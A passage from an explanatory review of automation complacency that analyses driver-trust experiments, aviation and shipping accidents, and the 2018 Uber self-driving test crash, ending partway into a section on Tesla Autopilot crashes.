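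Looking away still played some part. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash. Drivers also rated their trust after the crash, when "I trusted the car" was an easy explanation. Nobody drove the same route by hand, so the experiments can't show how many people would have hit the bag in an ordinary car with three seconds' notice.

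One driver who crashed may have relied on similarity. The driver said that the object was directly in the way and that the car "had braked towards the lead car all the time". The driver also said the car had made no errors so far. This explanation includes both similarity and frequency, but it comes from only one person, speaking afterwards.

If drivers expected the car to brake because the obstacle resembled the car in front, more of them should have hit the inflatable car than the rubbish bag. In the third experiment, eight of 30 drivers hit the inflatable car and eight of 30 hit the bag. This counts slightly against the similarity explanation, but groups of 30 would easily miss a moderate difference. The inflatable car also didn't look much like a real one, and drivers may treat any object in the way as similar enough to the car in front.

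### Other explanations

Some drivers may have looked at the object without taking it in. Four of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they hadn't noticed the bag before the car in front swerved, although the video showed their eyes pointing towards it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) likewise concludes that keeping one's eyes on the road isn't enough for a timely response when automation fails. People also miss hazards because they are rare, however much they trust the car, and the bag was the only obstacle in half an hour. Both explanations might apply to some of the drivers, but neither applies to the one who saw the bag and decided not to steer.

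Other drivers may have waited to see whether the car would brake. If the car usually brakes, the driver may not need to, but when there are only three seconds to react, waiting one second leaves two. Drivers may wait like this even if they trust the car very little, because they are unsure whether they or the car will act. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) discusses silent failures, in which the car misjudges a hazard and never asks the driver to take over. It cites an experiment in which drivers braked later after such failures than they did when driving manually. If drivers could see what the car had detected, some might not need to guess what it will do based on roads they have driven before.

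The test track may also have affected the results. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some people pointed out that hitting the object probably wasn't dangerous. Volvo employees might also think better of a Volvo than other drivers would.

Drivers may instead judge the car correctly and accept more risk. In *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), students inflated a balloon on a screen, earning a little money with each pump and losing it all if the balloon burst. They took less risk when a computer did the pumping, stopping after about 15 pumps instead of 17. In another experiment, participants took more risk and felt more in control when their decision aid was more reliable. A driver with a very reliable car might similarly feel in control and look away, even knowing that it can fail. However, the students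 were risking only pennies, and this explanation doesn't fit drivers who said they had expected the car to stop.

People could also extend their trust to new tasks without judging how similar the tasks are, if they form one general opinion of a machine. In Soh and colleagues' experiment, people's general trust in the robot correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with their trust in it on tasks of the same category and difficulty as those they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with their trust in it on tasks from the other category. So a general opinion explains part of people's trust in a machine on a given task, and similarity seems to explain some of the rest.

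### Recent models of trust and reliance

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, modelled trust from second to second. Sixteen people sat in a driving simulator with automation that never failed, though they didn't know this, and could switch it on or off. They reported their trust, perceived risk and mental workload at red lights and stop signs. In the model, trust changes according to

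*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

where *k* counts seconds, *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and *a*, *b* and *c* differ from person to person. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The driver keeps the automation on if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below one, or workload is above one.

With made-up values of *a* = 0.95, *b* = −0.01 and *c* = 0.04, trust settles at 0.8 on an easy road and falls towards 0.6 in a construction zone. A driver whose threshold is 0.7 would take over after 14 seconds in the zone, unless risk or workload gave her a reason to leave the automation on.

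The model fitted several participants well, and for most participants, trust, perceived risk or both determined when they used the automation. But Jeevanandam and Jain tested each person's model on the same drive they had used to build it, so the fit doesn't show that the model can predict how that person will behave on a new drive.

In the model, trust changes only with *d*, the complexity of the road. Drivers can see a construction zone, but a stopped vehicle on an otherwise easy road at night would leave *d* at 0 and trust at 0.8 until the driver noticed it. Drivers may behave this way, but an experiment in which the automation never fails can't test whether they do.

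Models also need to account for how trust changes after a failure, and the evidence on this conflicts. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), trust recovers slowly, but in early experiments by Lee and Moray it recovered soon after a fault. In Victor's second experiment, the car drifted out of its lane halfway through the drive, and 15 minutes later almost a third of the drivers still let it hit the bag. They may have regained their trust by then, or they may never have connected a car that drifts with one that doesn't brake. The similarity heuristic would predict the second explanation, because the two failures look nothing alike.

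An experiment could separate these explanations by varying how a road looks independently of how well the automation handles it. Drivers would rate how similar a set of road scenes are, spend several hours in a car whose automation handles some of them, and then drive through others that it can't handle. If drivers rely on similarity, they should watch the road least in the scenes they rated most similar to those the automation handled, even after being told that it will fail there.

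## What is the evidence from aviation and shipping?

Airline pilots and ships' officers, unlike most volunteers in a simulator, supervise automation for years, with hundreds of people on board. When they miss a failure, investigators can often use recordings to work out what the machine was doing second by second. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, has reported on three well-known cases. The crews had from a few minutes to a day and a half to notice that something was wrong.

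### A burnt-out light over the Everglades

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 was about to land in Miami with 176 people on board when the crew noticed that a green light hadn't come on to confirm that the nose wheel was down and locked. The pilots broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973), the captain then told the first officer to switch on the autopilot.

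The first officer took the light out and jammed it while putting it back. The captain tried to help him and sent the flight engineer into a compartment under the floor to look at the wheel. As the captain turned to give that order, he may have accidentally pushed the control column. A push of 15 or 20 pounds was enough to switch off the autopilot's altitude hold but leave the rest of the autopilot on. The plane now kept its nose at a steady angle, so a change in engine power could make it climb or sink. About two minutes later one of the pilots reduced power, probably because the plane was flying a little too fast, and it began to descend. It hit the ground 160 seconds later. The crash killed 99 people, and two more later died of their injuries.

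The altimeters were working and would have shown the descent. A chime sounded for half a second when the plane was 250 feet too low, 94 seconds before impact, but nobody mentioned it. An air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on his radar and asked the crew how things were coming along. He knew the display sometimes briefly showed wrong altitudes, and the crew's calm answer reassured him. Seven seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

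A pilot who checked the altimeter once a minute would have seen that the plane was too low with at least half a minute left to climb. Nobody did, because everyone in the cockpit was busy with the light, whose two bulbs had burnt out. The autopilot allowed them all to be distracted at once, since without it one of them would have had to keep flying. The NTSB similarly wrote that pilots supervise their instruments less as other tasks attract their attention, because they rely too much on automatic equipment. Twenty years later, Parasuraman's students also supervised their engine gauges less when they had other tasks to do.

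The crew also didn't know this part of the autopilot well. Eastern didn't allow its pilots to fly in the mode the plane had entered, so they had little chance to learn how light a touch would change its course. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *Lockheed Model L-1011* attributes the crash to "an inadvertent autopilot disconnection". But the autopilot was still steering the plane, which may have made it harder to notice that it had stopped holding the altitude.

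### An autopilot that hid the problem

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was ten hours out of Taipei, at 41,000 feet over the Pacific, when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The left engines were now pushing harder than the right ones, which makes a plane turn and roll to the right. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder. The Boeing 747's autopilot couldn't move the rudder, so it kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. Flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show that this hid the problem.

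| Time before the captain switched off the autopilot | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 min 20 s | 7° left | 2° left |
| 1 min 45 s | 20° left | 3° left |
| 1 min 7 s | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 52 s | At or near the limit | Level |
| 17 s | 22° left | 23° right |
| 0 s | 20° left | 64° right |

For almost three minutes after the engine stopped responding, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level looked nearly normal. The clearest sign of trouble was the angle of the control wheel, which pilots don't normally check when they scan their instruments. Because the autopilot was flying, the captain wasn't holding the wheel and didn't feel it turn. He was watching the airspeed, which was falling.

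In the last 50 seconds, the plane's roll to the right did show on the instrument next to the one he was watching. He didn't notice until he switched off the autopilot to push the nose down himself, at about the same time the first officer told him the plane was banking. The plane then rolled over and fell about 31,000 feet in less than two and a half minutes. The captain regained control when it came out of the clouds and he could see the horizon. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

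The captain had seconds to work out what the autopilot had been compensating for, and he became disoriented. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that good automatic control could hide a fault in this way.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his overreliance on the autopilot. It was after two in the morning in Taipei, so the investigators also considered fatigue and boredom, but they decided the captain had been alert to the situation as it developed. That alertness doesn't rule out fatigue, since a tired person might well follow one problem closely and stop looking at anything else.

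The same engine had lost power on two other flights in the previous four days, and both crews restarted it at a lower altitude without losing control. This shows that the crew of Flight 006 could have prevented the fall. But the logbook entries that the NTSB quotes don't mention the autopilot, so we can't conclude from them that the autopilot caused the different outcome.

A similar sequence killed 62 people in January 2021, when a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea after taking off from Jakarta. One thrust lever stuck, the automatic throttle kept pulling back the other, and the plane eventually rolled towards the weaker engine. Indonesia's accident investigators wrote in their 2022 final report that automation complacency and confirmation bias might have made the pilots monitor less actively.

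### Seventeen miles off course

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) explains that the GPS receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading and ignores drift from wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen behind the main console.

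The receiver also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to check the flag. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the radar map showed the ship exactly on course while the wind and sea pushed it west. More than 34 hours after the cable failed, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the grounding cost the owners about $7 million in damage and lost revenue.

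The officers had kept working throughout, marking the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver and said they never saw the letters beside them. They also relied on an alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. The receiver and the autopilot were now using the same speed and heading, so the two positions agreed and the alarm stayed silent. An independent radio-navigation system on board gave the correct position. Two officers said they had compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately. The depth alarm was still set to zero, as it was in harbour. If the crew had set it to three metres, as they usually did at sea, it might have warned them 40 minutes before the grounding.

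On the second evening, the chief officer was expecting a buoy that marked the start of the shipping lanes to Boston. A target appeared on the radar at about the right time, bearing and distance, and he took it for the buoy without seeing it. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck. His judgment fits Reason's similarity matching, and it was quite sensible, because a radar target where a buoy is expected is usually that buoy. But this is true only because the ship is usually at its plotted position.

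The next buoy never appeared, but the second officer, who had taken over the watch, told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His lookouts reported a yellow light almost two hours before the grounding, then red lights, which were on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. Finally they reported blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

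This is at least as much automation bias as complacency, because the officers were looking at the automation's display and believed it over other evidence. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. The NTSB describes another problem, which Wiener and his colleague Renwick Curry called primary/backup inversion. An alarm is meant to back up a person who checks the equipment, but the officers relied on the alarm and stopped checking.

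The same thing may have happened in Detroit in 1987, when a Northwest Airlines crew took off without extending the wing flaps and slats. As Prinzel recounts, the pilots hadn't used the checklist that would have caught the mistake, and the take-off warning system failed to warn them. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on the plane.

### What surveys and incident reports can establish

These accidents show that experienced crews can miss obvious signs for a long time, but not how often they do. Several researchers have looked for a wider pattern. In 1981, Wiener reported that more than half of 100 experienced airline captains considered complacency a leading factor in accidents. Their opinion is weak evidence of what causes accidents, because few captains have been in one and most will have read reports that already used the word "complacency".

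Kathleen Mosier and colleagues examined pilots' reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, Mosier's team found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents in which they suspected overreliance on automation. But someone reading an incident report may suspect overreliance partly because nobody noticed the problem, so the two judgments aren't independent.

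The 77% also excludes flights on which nothing went wrong. If pilots have similar lapses on 70% of ordinary flights, such an incident is only about 1.4 times as likely on a flight with a lapse as on one without (0.77/0.23 divided by 0.70/0.30). If they have lapses on 10% of ordinary flights, it is about 30 times as likely. We can't tell from incident reports which rate is closer to the truth, because pilots don't file reports about lapses on flights where nothing goes wrong.

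Pilots also choose whether to report, and they can only report what they noticed. An airline that encourages reporting may therefore appear to have more complacent pilots. Some monitoring failures never enter the database because the automation recovered before anyone looked. The reports are therefore useful for identifying the kinds of mistakes that occur, but not for measuring how common they are.

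Ken Funk and colleagues (1999) combined several kinds of evidence about cockpit automation, including accident reports and surveys, and ranked complacency among the top five factors. Agreement between different kinds of evidence is stronger evidence than a single survey, but it is weaker than it might seem if the captains surveyed formed their opinions by reading the accident reports.

Official investigations have better data but suffer from hindsight bias. Investigators know which instrument mattered, so they can list every moment when someone should have looked at it. The second officer of the Royal Majesty faced the missing buoy and the strange lights one at a time, and the map on his screen contradicted each. Other officers may often ignore odd lights and arrive safely, but nobody investigates those voyages. However, the second officer's false report to the captain was wrong regardless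 of what he knew at the time.

Recordings are more reliable than crews' memories. The crew of Flight 006 said that the instruments showing the plane's attitude had failed and that the other three engines had lost power. The NTSB concluded that neither had happened, and that the pilots had been unable to believe their instruments. That people can be so wrong about what they saw during an emergency is reason for some caution about their accounts of how much they trusted the automation beforehand.

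### Controllers and pilots in experiments

Experiments can include the ordinary cases that accident reports leave out. In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested a plan called Free Flight, under which pilots would keep their own distance from other aircraft and controllers would mostly watch. Controllers either directed or monitored the same simulated traffic, at moderate and heavy levels. According to the summary in *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, passive monitoring and heavy traffic each had a harmful effect.

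The traffic was the same, so harder conflicts in the monitoring task can't explain why the controllers did worse. The result suggests that taking away someone's active role can harm performance even among professionals. It is weaker evidence of complacency, because the controllers could have done worse without coming to trust anything. They may have been slower to understand the traffic because they hadn't given the instructions that produced it.

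Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers how they would handle incidents in a similar future system, where controllers would step in only for exceptions. They found that a controller who steps in early has little to justify overruling the pilots, while one who waits until the problem is obvious has little time left to solve it. The drivers on Volvo's test track who waited for the car to brake faced the same dilemma, with only three seconds to decide.

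Airline pilots also miss what their automation is doing. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks* (2007), Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 airline pilots during an hour-long simulated Boeing 747 flight. The pilots watched basic information such as speed and altitude much more than the displays showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to check the settings they had chosen, or to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. Sometimes they looked at the display but didn't work out what it meant for the flight.

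This is useful support for the accident reports because the researchers decided beforehand what the pilots should notice and recorded successes as well as failures. But the scenario was deliberately difficult, so the results don't show how often pilots miss changes on a normal flight. The pilots' habits also make some sense. Speed and altitude matter most, and a pilot who watches them will catch many automation failures without knowing which mode caused them. The Eastern crew would have been fine if they had watched their altitude and ignored the autopilot's display.

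The aviation industry is still debating how much to rely on human monitoring. In 2022, *Monitoring*, an article from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic control organisations, questioned whether future systems should push controllers into a monitoring role. It argued that controllers provide resilience in unforeseen situations, and that they develop their expertise by building a picture of the traffic and directing it themselves.

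### From the cockpit to the car

Applying these findings to drivers assumes that the general principles of how people work with automation hold across fields. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) notes that research at the time had started from this view. The assumption is more plausible for some findings than for others.

Airlines select and train their pilots, while almost anyone with a licence can buy a car with partial automation. The captain of Eastern 401 had 29,700 flying hours, and the captain of China Airlines 006 had over 15,000. The China Airlines captain had also practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training, and the procedure in his training manual was to adjust the rudder and switch off the autopilot. If pilots with this much training and experience can leave a reliable machine unwatched, general skill and experience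 are unlikely to stop drivers from doing the same.

They sometimes had much less experience with the automation itself. The Eastern captain had flown only 280 hours in that type of plane. None of the Royal Majesty's four navigating officers had worked on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and the second officer began standing watch alone after three weeks of training on the job. In this respect they resemble the owner of a new car, who may have driven for 30 years but never with partial automation. But a new owner hasn't yet seen the system work well for three and a half years, so she may be less complacent than they were.

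A cockpit also has at least two pilots. If they watched independently and each missed one failure in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. But everyone in the Eastern cockpit became absorbed in the same light, and the Royal Majesty's lookouts reported what they saw to an officer who trusted the screen. A second person helps only if they are watching something else and can get the first to listen. Most drivers are alone or with a passenger who doesn't know what the car can do.

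Procedures have similar limits. Good practice and Eastern's training required one pilot to monitor the flight at all times, but the captain never made sure anyone did. A private driver has no captain to assign the job and no checklist before each stretch of road.

The biggest difference is that drivers have much less time to notice a failure. The Eastern crew had 160 seconds from the start of the final descent, and a glance once a minute would have been enough. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 90 metres in three seconds, and a driver who looks up once a minute will miss nearly every failure that develops that quickly. Lapses that are harmless in a cruising airliner can therefore be fatal in a car. But drivers have the advantage of seeing the danger through the windscreen, whereas the Eastern pilots were flying on a moonless night and needed their instruments to judge their height.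 A car that leaves its lane is also easier to notice than a ship that drifts half a mile an hour.

So we can't estimate how often drivers miss failures from figures such as Mosier's 77%, or from how long the crews overlooked theirs. The ways the automation misled the crews are more likely to apply to driving. If a car's steering assistance drops out while the cruise control stays on, the driver is in much the same position as the Eastern crew, because the car still seems to be working. If a car keeps correcting for a soft tyre, it may hide the problem as the 747's autopilot did. And a driver who looks at the dashboard instead of the road to see whether the car has found its lane is checking the system against itself, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when they copied down the GPS position.

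Paid test operators are somewhere between pilots and private owners. Their employer can put a second person in the car, but they still have only a few seconds to react, as private owners do.

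## What went wrong in the 2018 Uber test-car crash?

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with driving software that Uber was developing for Level 4. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the software's records and from a camera that filmed Vasquez.

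### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected Herzberg, roughly 107 metres ahead.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car and Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | No response |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving | No response |
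| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking for one second |
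| 1 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car slowed a little before the impact, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. It hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

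The sensors tracked Herzberg the whole time, but the software couldn't predict where she was going. Anyone who saw her move from one lane to the next would have guessed that she was crossing the road. The software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed its classification, so each time it treated her as a new object. When it kept a classification long enough to predict a path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

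By the time the software detected an emergency, it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within the braking limits Uber had set. Uber had capped automatic braking at about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It had also programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard, in case the emergency was a false alarm or the operator took over. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the crash entirely. If hard braking could only make the crash less severe, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently.

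This is the same trade-off between misses and false alarms that a human supervisor faces. Uber accepted more misses to avoid braking hard for no reason, which can be sensible in unfinished software if a person reliably catches the misses. But the car gave no alert when the one-second wait began, so the operator had to notice the emergency without help. The alert came far too late for anyone to act on it.

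### Where Vasquez was looking

About 15 minutes before the drive, Vasquez took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below a tablet that operators used to report software problems. Her personal phone streamed the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 pm until 9:59, about a minute after the crash.

The car was moving for 31.5 minutes of the trip, and the operator spent 34% of that time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the console. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds and one lasted 6.9, so the final glance of about five seconds was not unusual for her. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road on the previous lap, about 23 minutes before the crash. At the speed limit there, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

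Vasquez told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet and that her personal phone was in her purse. The tablet's records show that she hadn't touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. In the critique *Death By Uber 1*, the human factors specialist Green reports another account, in which she was only listening to the show and was reading work messages on a second phone. The camera recorded the direction of her gaze, but the phone in the console was out of its view. According to Sperling (2018), police saw her appear to smirk or laugh at times while looking down. This is consistent with watching the show, but she could also have been laughing at something she only heard. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her visually.

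### Was there time to stop?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking, depending on when the driver could first have seen her. From 44 miles an hour, the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop with its brakes fully on. A driver who saw her when the radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, would therefore have had 3.5 seconds to start braking. But the car was then coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 74 metres away and had just entered the next lane. A driver who first saw her there would have had 1.9 seconds.

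This estimate is cautious because it subtracts the stopping time as if the car kept its full speed while braking. A car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed in the same time. Allowing for that, the driver would have had about 2.6 to 4.3 seconds. Braking later might still have saved Herzberg, because she was walking across the lane and a slower car would have given her more time to get clear.

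Darkness makes little difference here. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. In a police test, a driver spotted an officer with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That driver was going at 5 miles an hour and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would need to be closer. Still, 194 metres is far more than the 74 metres in the later of the two estimates.

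A better objection is that Vasquez was supervising the car rather than driving it. Green criticizes the police for using data on conventional drivers to analyse the crash, because supervisors of automation respond more slowly. In the simulator study by Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, supervisors were about 0.6 to 1 second slower. If someone driving manually would have needed 1.5 seconds to notice Herzberg and brake, an attentive supervisor might have needed 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. That is too long by the NTSB's lower figure but just short enough by the corrected one. So an attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, but with less time to spare than the police implied when they called it "entirely avoidable".

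### How the operator became the main safeguard

Uber expected its software to make mistakes and relied on the operator to catch them. Operators had to watch the road and the software, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and note anything unusual on the tablet. Other safeguards could have helped when an operator failed, but Uber had removed or neglected several.

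The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for resolving conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo's system would also have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, while Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before.

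Volvo had a reputation to protect, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested the same car model on a closed course with a crash dummy and a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars. Until the autumn of 2017, a colleague sat beside the driver, followed the software on a laptop and recorded its mistakes. Uber told the NTSB that the new tablet had made recording simple enough for one person, and that using one operator per car let it run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that some employees thought the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, which Uber denies.

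The second person often had a laptop to look at, so the main benefit may have been their presence, which made it harder for the operator to watch a talent show. Removing the second person also left the remaining operator to record problems, which meant looking away from the road.

Every car had a camera facing the driver, so Uber could have checked on its lone operators. But managers rarely looked at the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, retrained nine and fired the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. A supervisor told Wired that managers hadn't wanted operators to feel spied on.

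Uber knew about the danger of phones. It had posters near the drivers' lounge banning phone use in the driver's seat, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report*. But its self-driving division had no operational safety department or formal safety plan, and the head of operations also served as safety manager without any experience in the field. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck programme emailed executives to say that some car operators seemed poorly trained. Wired reports that he asked for a second operator in each car and a much smaller fleet.

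Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles in total. This record reflected the performance of the software and its operators together. It may have made the arrangement look safe, but if the operators took over whenever the software was about to make a serious mistake, the record could be excellent even if the software alone was dangerous. The operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them to watch for jaywalkers but had not programmed the software to expect jaywalking. The fleet's experience should have been a reason to keep a second operator, since it showed that jaywalkers were common and that the software depended on somebody noticing them.

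### The official findings and Uber's changes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car's software "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It lists three contributing factors at Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for dealing with operators' automation complacency

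It attributes all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired also contributed, as did insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department. Herzberg had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which investigators thought might have affected her judgment. Arizona required no application from companies testing with a person in the car. The state had an oversight committee, but IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that it met only twice.

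Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation that May. It resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with many changes.

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking off when Uber's software was driving | Volvo's emergency braking on |
| One-second wait before hard braking | No wait |
| No hard braking if it could only soften a crash | Hard braking even if it only softens a crash |
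| Earlier positions discarded after each reclassification | Earlier positions kept |
| Software didn't expect jaywalkers | Software could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere |
| One operator | Two operators |
| Cabin video rarely reviewed | Camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds |
| Up to 10 hours of driving, with a break at least every 4.5 hours | Up to 4 hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after 2 |
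| Top speed of 45 miles an hour | Top speed of 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop |

Uber also set up a separate safety department and began a wider safety management programme, which it expected to take four or five years. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is only modest evidence that the software had become safer in general, because its engineers already knew which crash to prevent. The changes to staffing and monitoring, however, don't require anyone to predict the next mistake.

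### Complacency, misconduct or both?

Vasquez was complacent under the behavioural definition, because she monitored the car less than Uber required and so missed its failure. Uber had set that standard before the crash, so the judgment doesn't rely on hindsight. But the same definition would cover a driver who watches television in any car, automated or not. To explain the crash, we need to know whether the car's reliability led her to stop monitoring it.

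The operator probably streamed a show deliberately. She had started it by 9:16, a few minutes before the car reached a public road and well before the final 19 minutes of automated driving, so she didn't start it because that drive was dull. The NTSB found no evidence that she was fatigued. She worked in a building with posters telling her not to use her phone. The investigators describe her 26.5-second look as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction".

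But a deliberate choice can still come from complacency. People often break rules that experience has led them to think are unnecessary. In a statement attached to the NTSB's findings, its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, explained the operator's behavior by saying that she had made the same trip successfully 73 times. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the number of trips alone what she had concluded from them.

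The similarity heuristic would also have suggested that looking away was safe. The operator was on the same road in the same car, and had looked away there for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap without harm. The important difference was that a person was crossing, which she could notice only by looking up. The crash illustrates well how similarity could mislead a supervisor, but nobody knows whether she compared the two laps.

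She took control only once that night, about 19 minutes before the crash, within three seconds of the car warning her that its software was disengaging. She may have come to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over, much as the Royal Majesty's officers relied on their alarm. One prompt response is very weak evidence of that, though, since an attentive operator would have responded promptly too.

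Her colleagues' behaviour is better evidence that the working conditions mattered. Wired describes an operator in Pittsburgh who took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Managers then showed him video in which he was still typing on his phone after the car had moved off, which he didn't remember doing. Another operator, who had designed one of the posters warning against phones, lost his job for photographing a plane's trail. Both said they wouldn't have done it with a second person in the car. Both had been fired and had reason to blame the company, but their lapses suggest that the problem wasn't confined to one careless employee.

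The car's reliability can't easily explain a lapse on an operator's first day alone, unless he had already learned to trust the software while working with a partner. Being unsupervised might be enough to explain it. Investigators would need to compare operators' behavior at different times and in different conditions to separate the two explanations.

| Evidence | Result that would suggest complacency | Result that would suggest misconduct unrelated to trust |
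|---|---|---|
| Vasquez's earlier shifts alone | She looked away more as trouble-free laps added up | She looked away just as much from the start |
| Her manual driving | She rarely used her phone | She used her phone about as often |
| Her glances after the software made a mistake | She watched more closely for a while | Her glances didn't change |
| Other operators with similar experience | Many also looked away more over time | Few did |

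Some of this comparison may once have been possible. According to the NTSB's factual report, Vasquez had driven for 234 hours, 152 of them in autonomous mode, which leaves 82 hours of manual driving. Video from before and after the autumn of 2017 could also have shown the second operator's effect, although any increase in phone use might have come from being alone rather than from trusting the car.

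The operator most likely broke the rule knowingly, after a long run of uneventful laps made breaking it seem safe. There is much stronger evidence that she knew she was breaking it than that the laps made it seem safe. We also can't tell how unusual she was among the 254 operators in Tempe, because Uber recorded its checks of the cabin video only when they found a violation. The 18 operators it caught could have been a large or very small share of those it checked.

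## What do crashes of partly automated private cars show?

After a crash of a privately owned car, there is often little record of where the driver was looking, because no employer reviews video of the driver. The NTSB has investigated only a handful of crashes involving Level 2 systems. Four of them, between 2016 and 2019, involved Tesla's Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car in front. In all four, the NTSB blamed the driver's overreliance on the automation, along with other causes.

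### Four Tesla crashes

| Crash | What happened | Evidence about the driver's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Car went under a lorry turning across its path; driver died | Car detected hands on the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot |
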